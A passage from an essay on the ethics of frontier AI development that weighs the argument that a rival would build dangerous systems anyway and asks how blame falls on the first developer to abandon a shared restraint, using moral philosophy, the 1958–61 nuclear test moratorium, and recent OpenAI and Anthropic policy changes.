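The result also depends on the developer's assumption that it is safer than its replacement. If both would carry a risk of 11 per cent, building never makes a disaster less likely. Every developer that argues its replacement would be worse believes that it is more careful than the others, and they cannot all be right.

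A third assumption is that only one of the two will build. If both do, the developer adds to the danger, like the second runner on Grace's thin ice. The combined risk is about 21 per cent if the two risks are independent, compared with 12 per cent for the replacement's system alone. Being certain that someone else will build is then no reason to build too. The developer has to show that it would take the other's place, as George would by filling the only vacancy, but the AI industry has no fixed number of developers.

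The example has so far left out the benefits of AI. If going without the system altogether would be as bad as a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the break-even value of *r* falls from 83 to 75 per cent. If it would be as bad as a 10 per cent risk, building is at least as good as abstaining whatever the replacement does. But a developer that believes this wants the system to exist anyway, so its case for building doesn't depend on a rival.

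A developer that excuses the dangers of its work by saying a rival would create them anyway must discount the benefits too. In another of Parfit's examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth is ready to replace anyone who leaves. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people. He should go, because the miners will be saved without him. By the same reasoning, a company that expects a rival to build an equally good model six months later can take credit only for bringing the model's medical discoveries forward by six months.

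### How replaceable a frontier developer is

The evidence about *r* is indirect. Amodei's remark that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that *r* is close to 1 for the next ordinary model. If one company cancelled such a model, customers would probably find something similar elsewhere within the year.

But rivals that learn from the leader would slow down without a leader to learn from, as in Gan's scenario of a paused race. So *r* may be high for a model one step beyond today's best but considerably lower for a system several steps further on, the kind that worries people most.

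The relevant figure is also the probability that a rival will build given that this developer has found a reason to stop, rather than the probability that it will build in general. A test result that alarms one company may alarm others if they see it. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within weeks of each other in 2026, after similar incidents, suggest that the two companies' decisions are not independent, though they do not prove that either would have stopped because of the other's findings. A company may therefore lower *r* by publishing the evidence that alarmed it. If it withholds that evidence, it has less right to complain that its rivals are continuing.

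A delay can be valuable even if replacement is certain (*r* = 1). Suppose the replacement needs an extra year, and safety researchers use that year to cut the risk of its system from 12 to 9 per cent. Abstaining is then safer than building a system with a 10 per cent risk. If the year brings more powerful chips but no progress on safety, waiting gains much less and could make the eventual system more dangerous.

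It is just as uncertain who the replacement would be. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, yet Google was still holding back its chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and became less cautious only afterwards. This one episode doesn't show which company would handle a far more powerful system better, but it does suggest that a founder can misjudge a rival's caution, and that entering a field to stop careless developers from controlling it can make the existing developers less careful. In the example, the same kind of effect raised the risk from 10 to 13 per cent.

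Glover recommends looking for side effects of this sort before accepting the argument that someone else will do it anyway. A chemist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful work, while the other applicants probably do not choose their jobs for the public good. His refusal on principle may influence his colleagues, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he may become more deceitful in the rest of his life. Glover admits that these effects are sometimes too weak to matter, and that a little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to accept the post.

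Williams likewise thinks that George is too obscure for his choice to set a precedent, but a frontier developer is not. Its rivals study its policies, governments consult its executives, and a decision to stop would be reported around the world. These side effects could therefore determine whether a company should stop, even though they are negligible in George's case.

### Whether saying it helps to make it true

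A forecast that rivals will not hold back can change what those rivals do. With the payoffs used earlier for the assurance game, a developer does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose two developers each put the chance at 60 per cent. The first then tells its investors that the second will build whatever happens. The second concludes that the first does not intend to hold back, and lowers its own estimate to 40 per cent. The second developer then builds, so the forecast comes true partly because the first developer made it.

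Glover calls such processes spirals and compares them to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells gives others a reason to sell. Spirals can start from a few acts and are hard to predict. They can also increase restraint, since each developer that visibly holds back gives the others more reason to expect restraint.

Someone who believes the replaceability argument might conclude that he should act on it without telling anyone. Glover accepts that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, may sometimes have to keep his reasoning secret, provided such cases are rare. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, attributes the need for secrecy to the worry that people would use specious versions of the argument to "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior".

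Secrecy is a poor solution for a company whose decisions put the public at risk. If it hides its reasons, nobody can check whether *r* is 95 per cent or whether the replacement would be worse. It would do better to publish its estimate and the conditions under which it would stop. Outsiders could then test the numbers, and rivals would learn that the company would prefer to hold back. If it says only that someone else will do it, rivals get the discouraging news that it expects others to go ahead, without learning of that preference.

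### Advice from someone who left the race

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams working to make advanced AI safe, and resigned after losing trust in its leaders. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (Saunders), he describes racing in terms that match the worse-replacement version. A developer races when it does something that would otherwise be bad for others, and justifies it on the grounds that its own victory would be better for the world than a rival's. He proposes eight principles for people in this position:

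1. Get the broadest and most legitimate authority for a decision that circumstances allow.
2. Do not expose others to significant risks without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
3. Have a plan for leaving the race.
4. Keep accurate information about where the competitors are.
5. Weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of racing.
6. Make a serious attempt at alternatives, such as negotiation.
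7. Do not give power to people or institutions that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer live up to your own principles.

The principle about evidence would rule out most uses of the replaceability argument. Saunders thinks that benefits 1.1 times the costs do not justify a significant risk to others, but that benefits ten times the costs might, if the people making the estimate are confident they are not off by a factor of ten. In the worked example, a developer certain of being replaced imposes a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 12 per cent risk, a ratio of 1.2. An error of a few percentage points in either figure could reverse the answer, and nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI that precisely.

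A defender of building can reply that such a high standard may lead to more deaths. If the disaster would kill everyone on Earth, lowering its chance from 12 to 10 per cent is equivalent, on average, to saving about 160 million people. It seems perverse to give that up because the evidence is good but doesn't meet the standard. Saunders fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, because some failures cannot be undone. He also thinks that people who have spent years building something find it hard to think critically about its dangers, so he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision.

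His principles about information and exit come from the history of the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would otherwise build the bomb first, a version of the argument that someone worse will do it if we don't. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. Most of his colleagues stayed, although the reason many of them had joined no longer applied. A developer that justifies its work by pointing to a careless rival should likewise be able to say what news about that rival would make it stop. Saunders warns against racing one's own shadow, and notes that a competitor that has kept close by copying may be unable to overtake.

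For an individual employee, the argument can also be a reason to stay. The company will fill her post if she leaves, perhaps with someone who cares less about safety, so her position is closer to George's than her employer's is. When OpenAI was drafting its first Preparedness Framework, Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release the most dangerous systems unless the company could reduce their risk, and OpenAI adopted one. Many or all of the people who spoke up have since left, which probably made the next such discussion easier for anyone who disagreed with them.

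Saunders nevertheless thinks that leaving is the safest default for people who are denied information, see bad decisions go uncorrected and cannot hold their leaders to account. The argument for staying because a replacement would be worse assumes that the employee still has some influence. If she has none, her replacement can hardly do worse, and by staying, she may reassure outsiders who would otherwise be more suspicious.

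### Justification and excuse

For a consequentialist, the argument can justify building only if someone else is likely enough to do so anyway, and if the developer is safer than that replacement and unlikely to speed up the rest of the field. The developer must also build in the safest way that would still keep the replacement out. If a company needs a three-month lead to keep out a careless rival, the rival does not justify cutting safety tests to gain a fourth month.

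A company's small contribution to the risk is no defence either. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which the results are bad when enough people act in a certain way, yet no single person's act seems to make any difference. Glover answers one form of this problem with a story about a hundred bandits. In their first raid on a village, each takes one villager's bowl of beans. A week later, each takes a single bean from every one of the hundred bowls, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. By the same reasoning, if ten developers each add half a percentage point to the risk of disaster, each is responsible for its share of the increase.

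The story is no reply to a bandit who says that another bandit is waiting outside to take any bean he leaves. To answer him, a consequentialist has to ask how certain it is that the other bandit is there. Even a slight chance that restraint will make a difference can be enough to justify it if it requires no sacrifice. Parfit argues in his 1988 draft that in that case a person should act as if enough others might join in, because this cannot make things worse and might make them better. A developer usually gives something up by showing restraint, so it has to weigh that loss against the chance of making a difference.

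Those who hold that some acts are wrong whatever others do can reach a verdict without estimating *r*. A hired killer does wrong even if others would take the job. They still have to decide whether building a dangerous AI is such an act. People impose small risks on each other all the time, by driving or by building dams, and few moralists forbid it. A 10 per cent risk of disaster is far larger, and the people exposed to it have not agreed to it. Anyone who thinks that imposing this risk violates their rights will not accept a rival's willingness to do the same as an excuse.

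Some people who believe in such limits would still allow exceptions to prevent something much worse, as Williams probably would for Jim. The gap between 10 and 12 per cent is a weak basis for an exception, because the developer would be imposing most of the danger it claims to avert. If the choice were between a 1 per cent risk and a 50 per cent one, many of them would say the developer should build.

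Competitors' behavior can also change what is fair to demand of a company. In a 1991 article on business, the ethicist Ronald Green argued that "everyone's doing it" can sometimes justify conduct that is less than ideal, and he proposed five conditions for telling when. This defense is strongest for practices like setting an opening price higher than the seller expects to get. Buyers know about the practice and allow for it, so a seller who refuses to join in loses money and protects nobody. Most of the people a careless AI developer endangers are not its customers, and they cannot allow for the risk in this way.

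The argument is a weak excuse. Someone who offers an excuse, rather than a justification, admits doing wrong and asks for less blame. Duress and honest ignorance are good excuses because they concern the state of the person who acted, but whether someone else would have done the same thing has no bearing on that state. George's poverty might lead us to blame him less for taking the job, but the keener chemist's willingness to take it would not. In the same way, a start-up about to run out of money has some claim to leniency that a company earning billions of dollars a quarter does not.

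If Jim refused and the captain said this left him "with no alternative" but to kill the captives, Williams writes, the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Jim's refusal would give the soldiers an opportunity, but the decision to shoot would still be theirs. A rival's carelessness likewise makes it harder for a developer to keep its safeguards, but the developer still decides whether to drop them.

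The inevitability of an outcome can reduce blame only if it influenced the decision. Parfit distinguishes two gunmen who shoot a man independently from two who each shoot him only because they know the other is about to. The independent gunmen meant to kill, and neither can use the other's bullet in his defence, because it was a coincidence. With the other pair, Parfit thinks we have to ask why they shot at all if the man was going to die anyway. The same distinction applies to AI developers. If a developer would have built the system even without a rival, the rival is irrelevant to how much we should blame it. If it built the system only because it was sure a rival would, it still has to explain what it hoped to achieve and how carefully it had checked that the rival would go ahead.

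## Whether the first to defect is more responsible than those who follow

A developer that drops a shared restraint because it expects its rivals to do so may still be the first to drop it. Many people would blame it more than the developers that follow, since they were still holding back when it acted. But going first may be only a matter of timing, and a company that abandons the same safeguards a month later exposes the public to the same danger.

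### Cause, blame and repair

"Responsible" has at least three meanings here. An actor is causally responsible for the collapse of a restraint to the extent that it made the collapse more likely. It is blameworthy if it acted wrongly without a good excuse. It may also have a duty to repair the damage, by resuming its restraint, warning people who relied on that restraint, or compensating them.

Suppose a developer sees convincing but false evidence that a rival has secretly begun an unaudited training run. The developer stops its own audits, and the rival sees this and stops too. The developer caused the audits to end, but it deserves little blame if it checked the evidence as well as it could. Once it learns of its mistake, it has a duty to restart the audits and explain itself to the rival.

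A later defector can do more than the first to cause a collapse. If a restraint has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing within a year when nobody defects, 30 per cent when one company does, and 90 per cent when two do, the first defection adds 20 percentage points and the second adds 60. But the first may also provoke the second. If another company is 60 per cent likely to follow, the chance of collapse after the first defection is 66 per cent, 56 points higher than before. Whether to attribute 20 points or 56 to the first defector depends on how far it is responsible for its followers' choices.

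### Why going first may be worse

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he gains by it. Hobbes's reply covers cases where the other party has already kept its side or some power can compel both to do so. He argues that everyone needs allies to survive, and that nobody who understood what the Foole had done would accept him as one. The Foole may get away with it, but only through other people's mistakes, which he cannot count on.

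While a restraint is working, each developer benefits from the others holding back. The first to defect has taken that benefit and then abandons the restraint. A developer that follows is less answerable to a rival that has already defected.

The Foole's case is strongest when betraying his allies would gain him so much that he no longer needs them. Hobbes's example is the seizure of a kingdom, which would let a man disregard "the power of other men". Some developers expect the first superintelligence to bring this kind of power. Hobbes replies that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win, and that by winning he would teach others to overthrow him in the same way. A developer with a long lead might answer that it can expect to win. Even if Hobbes's reply succeeds, it mainly shows that defecting is imprudent, and we still need a principle of fairness or of promising to explain whom the defector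 wrongs.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955) that people who limit their own freedom under common rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he restricted it to arrangements that are just and whose benefits a person has willingly accepted. A developer that trains at full speed while its rivals hold back uses their restraint to overtake them.

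Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot put us in their debt by giving us things we never asked for. In his example, neighbours take turns running a public address system, and a man who has enjoyed listening from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes. A developer that never agreed to restraint can make the same argument, but the argument is much weaker for one that sought the benefits by advertising its restraint to recruits, customers and governments.

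Under the principle of fair play, early followers are almost as blameworthy as the first defector. If five companies observe the same restraint, the first to abandon it takes advantage of four others, the next takes advantage of three, and the last takes advantage of nobody. Blame on this principle therefore declines gradually from the first defector to the last.

T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectations the promise creates. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river. The first man's spear has landed on the second man's side, and the second man's boomerang has landed on the first man's side. The first man leads the second to believe that he will return the boomerang if he gets his spear back. The second man returns the spear, but the first walks off with it without returning the boomerang. Scanlon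 thinks this is wrong even if the two have no shared custom of promising.

On his account, someone who deliberately assures another person that he will do something, knowing that she wants the assurance, must do it unless she releases him or he has a special justification. Warning her that he has changed his mind is not enough. If he merely led people to rely on him, he must only take reasonable steps to keep them from losing by it, and a timely warning may be enough. A developer therefore owes its rivals more if it published its policy to assure them than if it only let them read it. A company that promised restraint only while its rivals kept to it breaks no promise to them if it abandons restraint after one of them does.

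The first developer to defect can usually foresee that others will follow. In an assurance game, developers hold back because they trust the others to do the same, and the first defection destroys that trust. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race chose Unsafe more often after an opponent had done so. A developer that understands this and defects anyway has accepted the risk that every developer will abandon restraint. The last to defect doesn't add to that risk, because all the others have already defected.

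### What the first defector can say in its defence

Hobbes also supplies a defence, which a developer can fairly cite when critics want it to stop training before its rivals do. He holds that where no power can enforce agreements, a promise by both sides to act later becomes void on any reasonable suspicion. Whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy", because nothing assures him that the other will perform afterwards. Hobbes thinks people should give up their freedom only when others are willing to do so too.

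Fear that rivals will not hold back is a better excuse for refusing to begin a restraint than for ending one. A developer that leaves while its rivals are holding back has not had to go first. It can answer that it must trust them again each month, but Hobbes requires the fear to come from something that happened after the agreement, "some new fact, or other signe of the Will not to performe". A company that knew it had careless competitors when it made its promise therefore cannot use them as an excuse, though evidence that one of them had since started a secret training run might excuse it.

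Suppose such evidence appears, and the developer now thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to defect. With the payoffs used earlier for the assurance game, defecting at once is worth 1.8 on average and holding back is worth 1.6, so defection looks reasonable. But if the developer could first find out what the rival will do and then match it, it could expect 2.2, so finding out is worth up to 0.4. Reasonable fear is thus a much better excuse for a developer that had no means of checking than for one that could have checked but never tried. Asking the rival may not be enough, since a rival that planned to defect would lie, so checking may require an outside inspection.

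The first defector may also say that the restraint was about to collapse anyway. If the chance of collapse was already 90 per cent, the defector's departure can have added no more than 10 percentage points. That reduces its causal responsibility, but it does not excuse a company that made collapse likely in the first place, for instance by telling everyone that the restraint would not last. A restraint that is about to collapse may also still be useful. If it would have held for another six months, and researchers would have used that time to make the systems safer, the defector has deprived them of it.

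In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that the duty to help others never requires anyone to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. Suppose a delay would cost a developer 2 per cent of its annual revenue if its rivals delayed too, but 10 per cent if it delayed alone. On Murphy's principle, it may refuse to delay alone for the full period, but it must still sacrifice 2 per cent. If the cost is proportional to the length of the delay, it should delay alone for a fifth of the time. Anthropic's 14-day wait roughly fits this pattern, since Amodei also asked for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

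The principle helps followers more than the first defector, because the first defector's partners are still doing their share. The first defector can appeal to it only by pointing to developers that never joined. Critics also doubt the principle itself. Most people think that if two bystanders could each save one of two drowning children and one walks off, the other should save both.

Murphy's principle also covers only the duty to help, not the duty to avoid harming people. A factory may not poison a river just because a factory upstream does. If releasing an unsafe model imposes a risk on the public, rather than merely failing to protect it, other developers' carelessness doesn't reduce a company's duty.

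### Whether followers can pass the blame back

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Tony Honoré studied how courts and ordinary people trace harm to its causes. They found that people usually don't hold someone responsible for harm that a second person then causes by a free, deliberate and informed act. If a builder leaves bricks by the road and a stranger throws one through a window, we say the stranger broke the window, not the builder.

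An act is not free in this sense if someone does it to escape danger. In the English case of Scott v Shepherd (1773), a man threw a lighted firework into a market. Two people in turn threw it away to protect themselves and the goods on sale, and it burst in another man's face, blinding him in one eye. The court held the original thrower liable. A developer that would go bankrupt within months if it did not follow its rivals resembles the people in the market, while a profitable one that had been hoping for a pretext resembles the stranger with the brick.

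Hart and Honoré also allow that someone can be responsible for giving others an opportunity to do harm. A decorator who leaves a client's house unlocked may have to pay for what a thief takes, although the thief acted freely, because the decorator was supposed to guard against theft. In the numerical example, then, the first defector is responsible for the full 56 points if its follower had little choice, or if the first defector had undertaken to keep the restraint from collapsing. Otherwise it is responsible for closer to 20.

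Blaming the first defector more does not mean blaming its followers less. A burglar who enters through a door that an earlier burglar forced is still a burglar. People sometimes treat blame as a fixed quantity, like compensation, where if one company pays more of a $10 million loss, the others pay less. But how much blame a follower deserves depends on its own promises, its reasons, and whether it could have protested or waited.

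The duty to repair can also pass to the follower. Hobbes's laws of nature tell people to pardon those who repent and guarantee their future conduct, and to aim retribution at future good. If the first defector offers to stop and let inspectors in, a follower that keeps racing becomes responsible for the race continuing.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years from November 1958. McDonnell (2023) describes how this happened in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if the other two did. The Americans were about to start a series of their own, and they went ahead with it, adding tests in case a halt followed. In August, President Eisenhower offered to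 suspend testing for a year once negotiations on a permanent ban began on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed. Both sides then hurried to test while they could. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the Americans and the British had stopped.

It is debatable whether those last two tests were a defection, because Moscow had not clearly joined the new suspension. In any case, they gave the United States an excuse to resume testing. Eisenhower (1958) declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the tests had released his country from its offer, but that it would continue its suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. A breach does not force others to follow, and this restraint survived because the United States chose to maintain its suspension.

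The negotiations soon ran into trouble over how to detect cheating. American scientists had thought that a monitoring network could detect underground explosions as small as about 5 kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT), but new data raised the figure to about 20. Washington therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would accept. In February 1959 a State Department official, Douglas Dillon, told a White House meeting that propaganda now mattered most, and that American tactics would aim to keep the Russians from blaming the United States for the failure.

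That August, Washington extended its suspension of nuclear tests to the end of the year. Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) reports that the Soviet government responded by pledging not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did. Time observed that it was now up to America either to leave the suspension in place or to risk "the propaganda loss of starting first".

Some Americans wanted to take that risk. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued for new tests, saying "we cannot afford to fall behind", according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, preferred to say publicly that the United States had no present intention of testing but reserved the right to do so, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) took a similar position in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of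 the Voluntary Moratorium*, declaring the United States free to resume testing from the new year but promising to announce any resumption in advance.

This ended the American promise, but the United States still exploded no bomb for the next 20 months. Its weapons laboratories did carry out secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields. McDonnell thinks that such tests at least violated the moratorium's spirit.

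France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and had exploded four by the following spring. It had never joined the moratorium, so it did not defect. But it was a NATO ally of the United States and Britain, and Moscow could argue that a French test was a test by a Western power. The argument is weak on the wording, since France could not "resume" tests it had never held. The Soviet Union also refrained from testing for more than 18 months after the first French explosion.

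On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb about two days later. Its announcement, quoted in a hostile Time report, blamed NATO's aggressive policy, the French tests and West German rearmament. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had some reason to doubt American restraint. The two powers were in a dangerous dispute over Berlin, and President Kennedy was considering whether to resume tests. According to McDonnell, each side had also been looking since the spring for a way to resume testing that would leave the other with the blame.

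None of this shows that an American test was imminent. American negotiators had presented new proposals that week, and a nuclear test takes so long to arrange that the Russians must have been preparing theirs while they negotiated. In a secret estimate, the CIA (1961) judged that Berlin had almost certainly played a major role in the decision. Khrushchev reportedly told two British politicians that he wanted to shock the West into negotiating over Germany. If that was his reason, he acted to apply pressure rather than out of fear of being overtaken.

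On 6 September 1961, Khrushchev told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the Soviet nuclear tests had made Kennedy's position harder, because opponents would accuse Kennedy of being intimidated if he supported peace, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). The tests had already begun by then, but Khrushchev had probably realized this before they started.

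The United States quickly followed the Soviet Union in resuming nuclear tests. Kennedy (1961), in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, gave the order on 5 September and said "We have no other choice". Yet on 31 August the White House (1961) had said he was entirely confident in the size of the American stockpile. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had recommended spending weeks on appeals to Moscow first, and postponing American tests if it agreed to stop. Kennedy did not have to act immediately. In his favour, he chose underground tests that would produce no fallout, and kept open until 9 September an offer to ban atmospheric tests.

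Britain was even less eager to follow. In *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, Moore finds that the government's archives show great reluctance to resume testing and no strong lobbying for it by soldiers or atomic scientists.

| Government | What it did | What it had promised | Notice it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, December 1959 | Declared itself free but exploded no bomb | To suspend tests until 31 December | Promised to announce any test in advance |
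| France, February 1960 | Tested for the first time | Nothing | Owed none under the moratorium |
| Soviet Union, September 1961 | Resumed tests | Not to test unless the Western powers did | About two days |
| United States, September 1961 | Resumed tests underground | Only to give notice | Ten days |

Most of the blame at the time fell on Moscow. In July, India had written in a memorandum, quoted in Stevenson's *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations* (1961), that any state that resumed testing would be "primarily responsible" for the consequences. India's rule is easy to apply and gives every state advance warning, but it assigns primary responsibility only by who acts first, regardless of what the others have promised or threatened. The reaction was more mixed at Belgrade, where leaders of non-aligned countries were meeting that week. *Soviet Atom Test Shocks Delegates* reports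 that President Nkrumah of Ghana expressed shock at the Soviet test, while according to Time, President Tito of Yugoslavia condemned France for ignoring UN resolutions on testing.

Governments also had their own reasons to assign blame, so their statements are poor evidence of who was responsible. The White House (1961) spoke of the Soviet Union's "heavy responsibility before all humanity", but Stevenson privately called the Soviet announcement "a bonanza". The dates and pledges are better evidence, and they count most heavily against the Soviet Union, which broke its written pledge with two days' notice while the Americans and British were still observing the restraint. If the United States had announced a test in January 1960 and carried it out, it would have defected first but broken no promise.

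Restoring limits on testing took two years. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France did not sign the treaty, which also left out underground tests because the three governments still could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

### Six tests

The moratorium and the philosophers' arguments suggest six things to ask about anyone accused of defecting first.

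1. Was the restraint shared and in force? An actor that stops holding back betrays no one if the others were holding back for reasons of their own.
2. Had the actor undertaken it? The Soviet Union had given a pledge in 1959, and France had not.
3. Were others complying? The answer should cover those who joined the restraint, because outsiders such as France can weaken it without breaking it.
4. Was its fear well founded? It needs evidence that is newer than its promise and concerns what a particular rival is about to do.
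5. Did it give notice and seek assurance first? Notice lets others prepare, but only a request for assurance gives them a chance to save the restraint.
6. Could it foresee that others would follow? If so, it answers for more of the damage.

A defection is worse if it breaks a promise. It is easier to excuse if the actor had good reason to fear that others would defect, or had seriously tried to get assurance that they would not. An actor that did not defect may still have broken a promise to someone or endangered the public.

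### OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

| Test | OpenAI's escape clause, April 2025 | Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and in force? | Doubtful, since each Seoul signatory set its own limits | Doubtful, since no rival is known to have held back because Anthropic did |
| Undertaken? | Yes, at Seoul, with no exception for careless rivals | Yes, with a broad exception from October 2024 |
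| Others complying? | No known breach, but two rivals had already reserved exceptions | No known breach, and OpenAI still promised to halt at its Critical threshold |
| Fear well founded? | Depends on the case, since OpenAI must first confirm what a rival has done | Disputed, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen |
| Notice and assurance? | Published the clause and promised to announce any use of it | Published the change the day it took effect, with no public sign of a prior approach to rivals |
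| Followers foreseeable? | Yes, since companies read each other's policies | Yes, since many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's |

Both OpenAI's clause and Eisenhower's statement of December 1959 kept a restraint in place while announcing that it might end. The clause is narrower, because Eisenhower reserved the right to resume nuclear testing regardless of what Moscow did. Defenders can say that a company cannot be the first to defect if it relaxes its safeguards only after a rival has gone ahead without them, and that the clause may even discourage rivals from doing so. Critics can answer that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and Hobbes thought no one was fit to judge their own case.

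The clause also applies whether or not the careless rival ever joined a restraint. DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of DeepSeek while the other signatories kept theirs, it would be doing what the Soviet Union did when it cited the French tests. People who think the danger depends on every developer would accept that reason, but those who think signatories owe something to each other would call OpenAI the first defector.

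People disagree mainly about whether anything new justified Anthropic's change. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so under Hobbes's rule their existence does not release it from its promise. Karnofsky could cite something newer, a security standard that he thought Anthropic could not meet in time without a long pause. But Hobbes also says that someone whose promise turns out to be impossible to keep still owes "the unfeigned endeavour of performing as much as is possible". Anthropic's defenders would say that its safety roadmap is that endeavour. Its critics would say that a pause was possible and that Anthropic did not want to accept the losses it would bring.

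They can also disagree about whether Anthropic gave enough notice. Outsiders had no time to object, but Anthropic says it had not yet built a model that the old rules would have stopped. If so, its rivals, like Moscow in 1959, learned that the promise had ended before the other side did anything it had ruled out. There is no public sign, however, that Anthropic sought assurances from other developers before it dropped the promise. It made its conditional offer to slow down only in June.

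On this evidence neither company was a first defector, because nobody has shown that the restraint was shared. Anthropic has more to answer for than OpenAI, because it withdrew a promise on which people say they had relied, while OpenAI has only reserved a right. Hobbes distinguishes the injury of a broken agreement, which is done to the person who received the promise, from the damage, which may fall on someone else. If Anthropic assured recruits that it would pause, the injury was to them. Any added danger would fall on the public, who can object to it whether or not anyone made them a promise.

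### Companies, leaders and staff

A promise made in an organisation's name still binds the organisation after the people who made it have left. Kennedy kept Eisenhower's promise to announce any new nuclear test in advance. For the same reason, the duty to repair the harm from a broken promise falls mainly on the company, which has the money and authority to restore a safeguard, correct what it told people and compensate those who lost by relying on it. A new chief executive cannot disown that duty by saying a predecessor made the promise.

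Blame falls more heavily on the people who knew the facts and made the decision. If the February change was wrong, no director on Anthropic's unanimous board can escape blame by pointing out that the motion would have passed without their vote, just as neither of Parfit's two gunmen can escape blame by pointing out that the other's bullet would have killed the victim anyway. A director would have a real defence if they had voted against such a change, resigned over it, or been misled by the executives about the risks.

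Responsibility varies more among employees. An engineer who learns of a change from the public announcement did not cause it, but she has to decide whether to keep working under the new policy. An employee who assured a recruit that the old promise was firm bears some responsibility, even if he had no say in dropping it. Drake Thomas accepted part of the blame on roughly these grounds. He could not have restored the pledge by himself, but an employee in his position can tell the people he misled what has changed before they make another decision that depends on the pledge.
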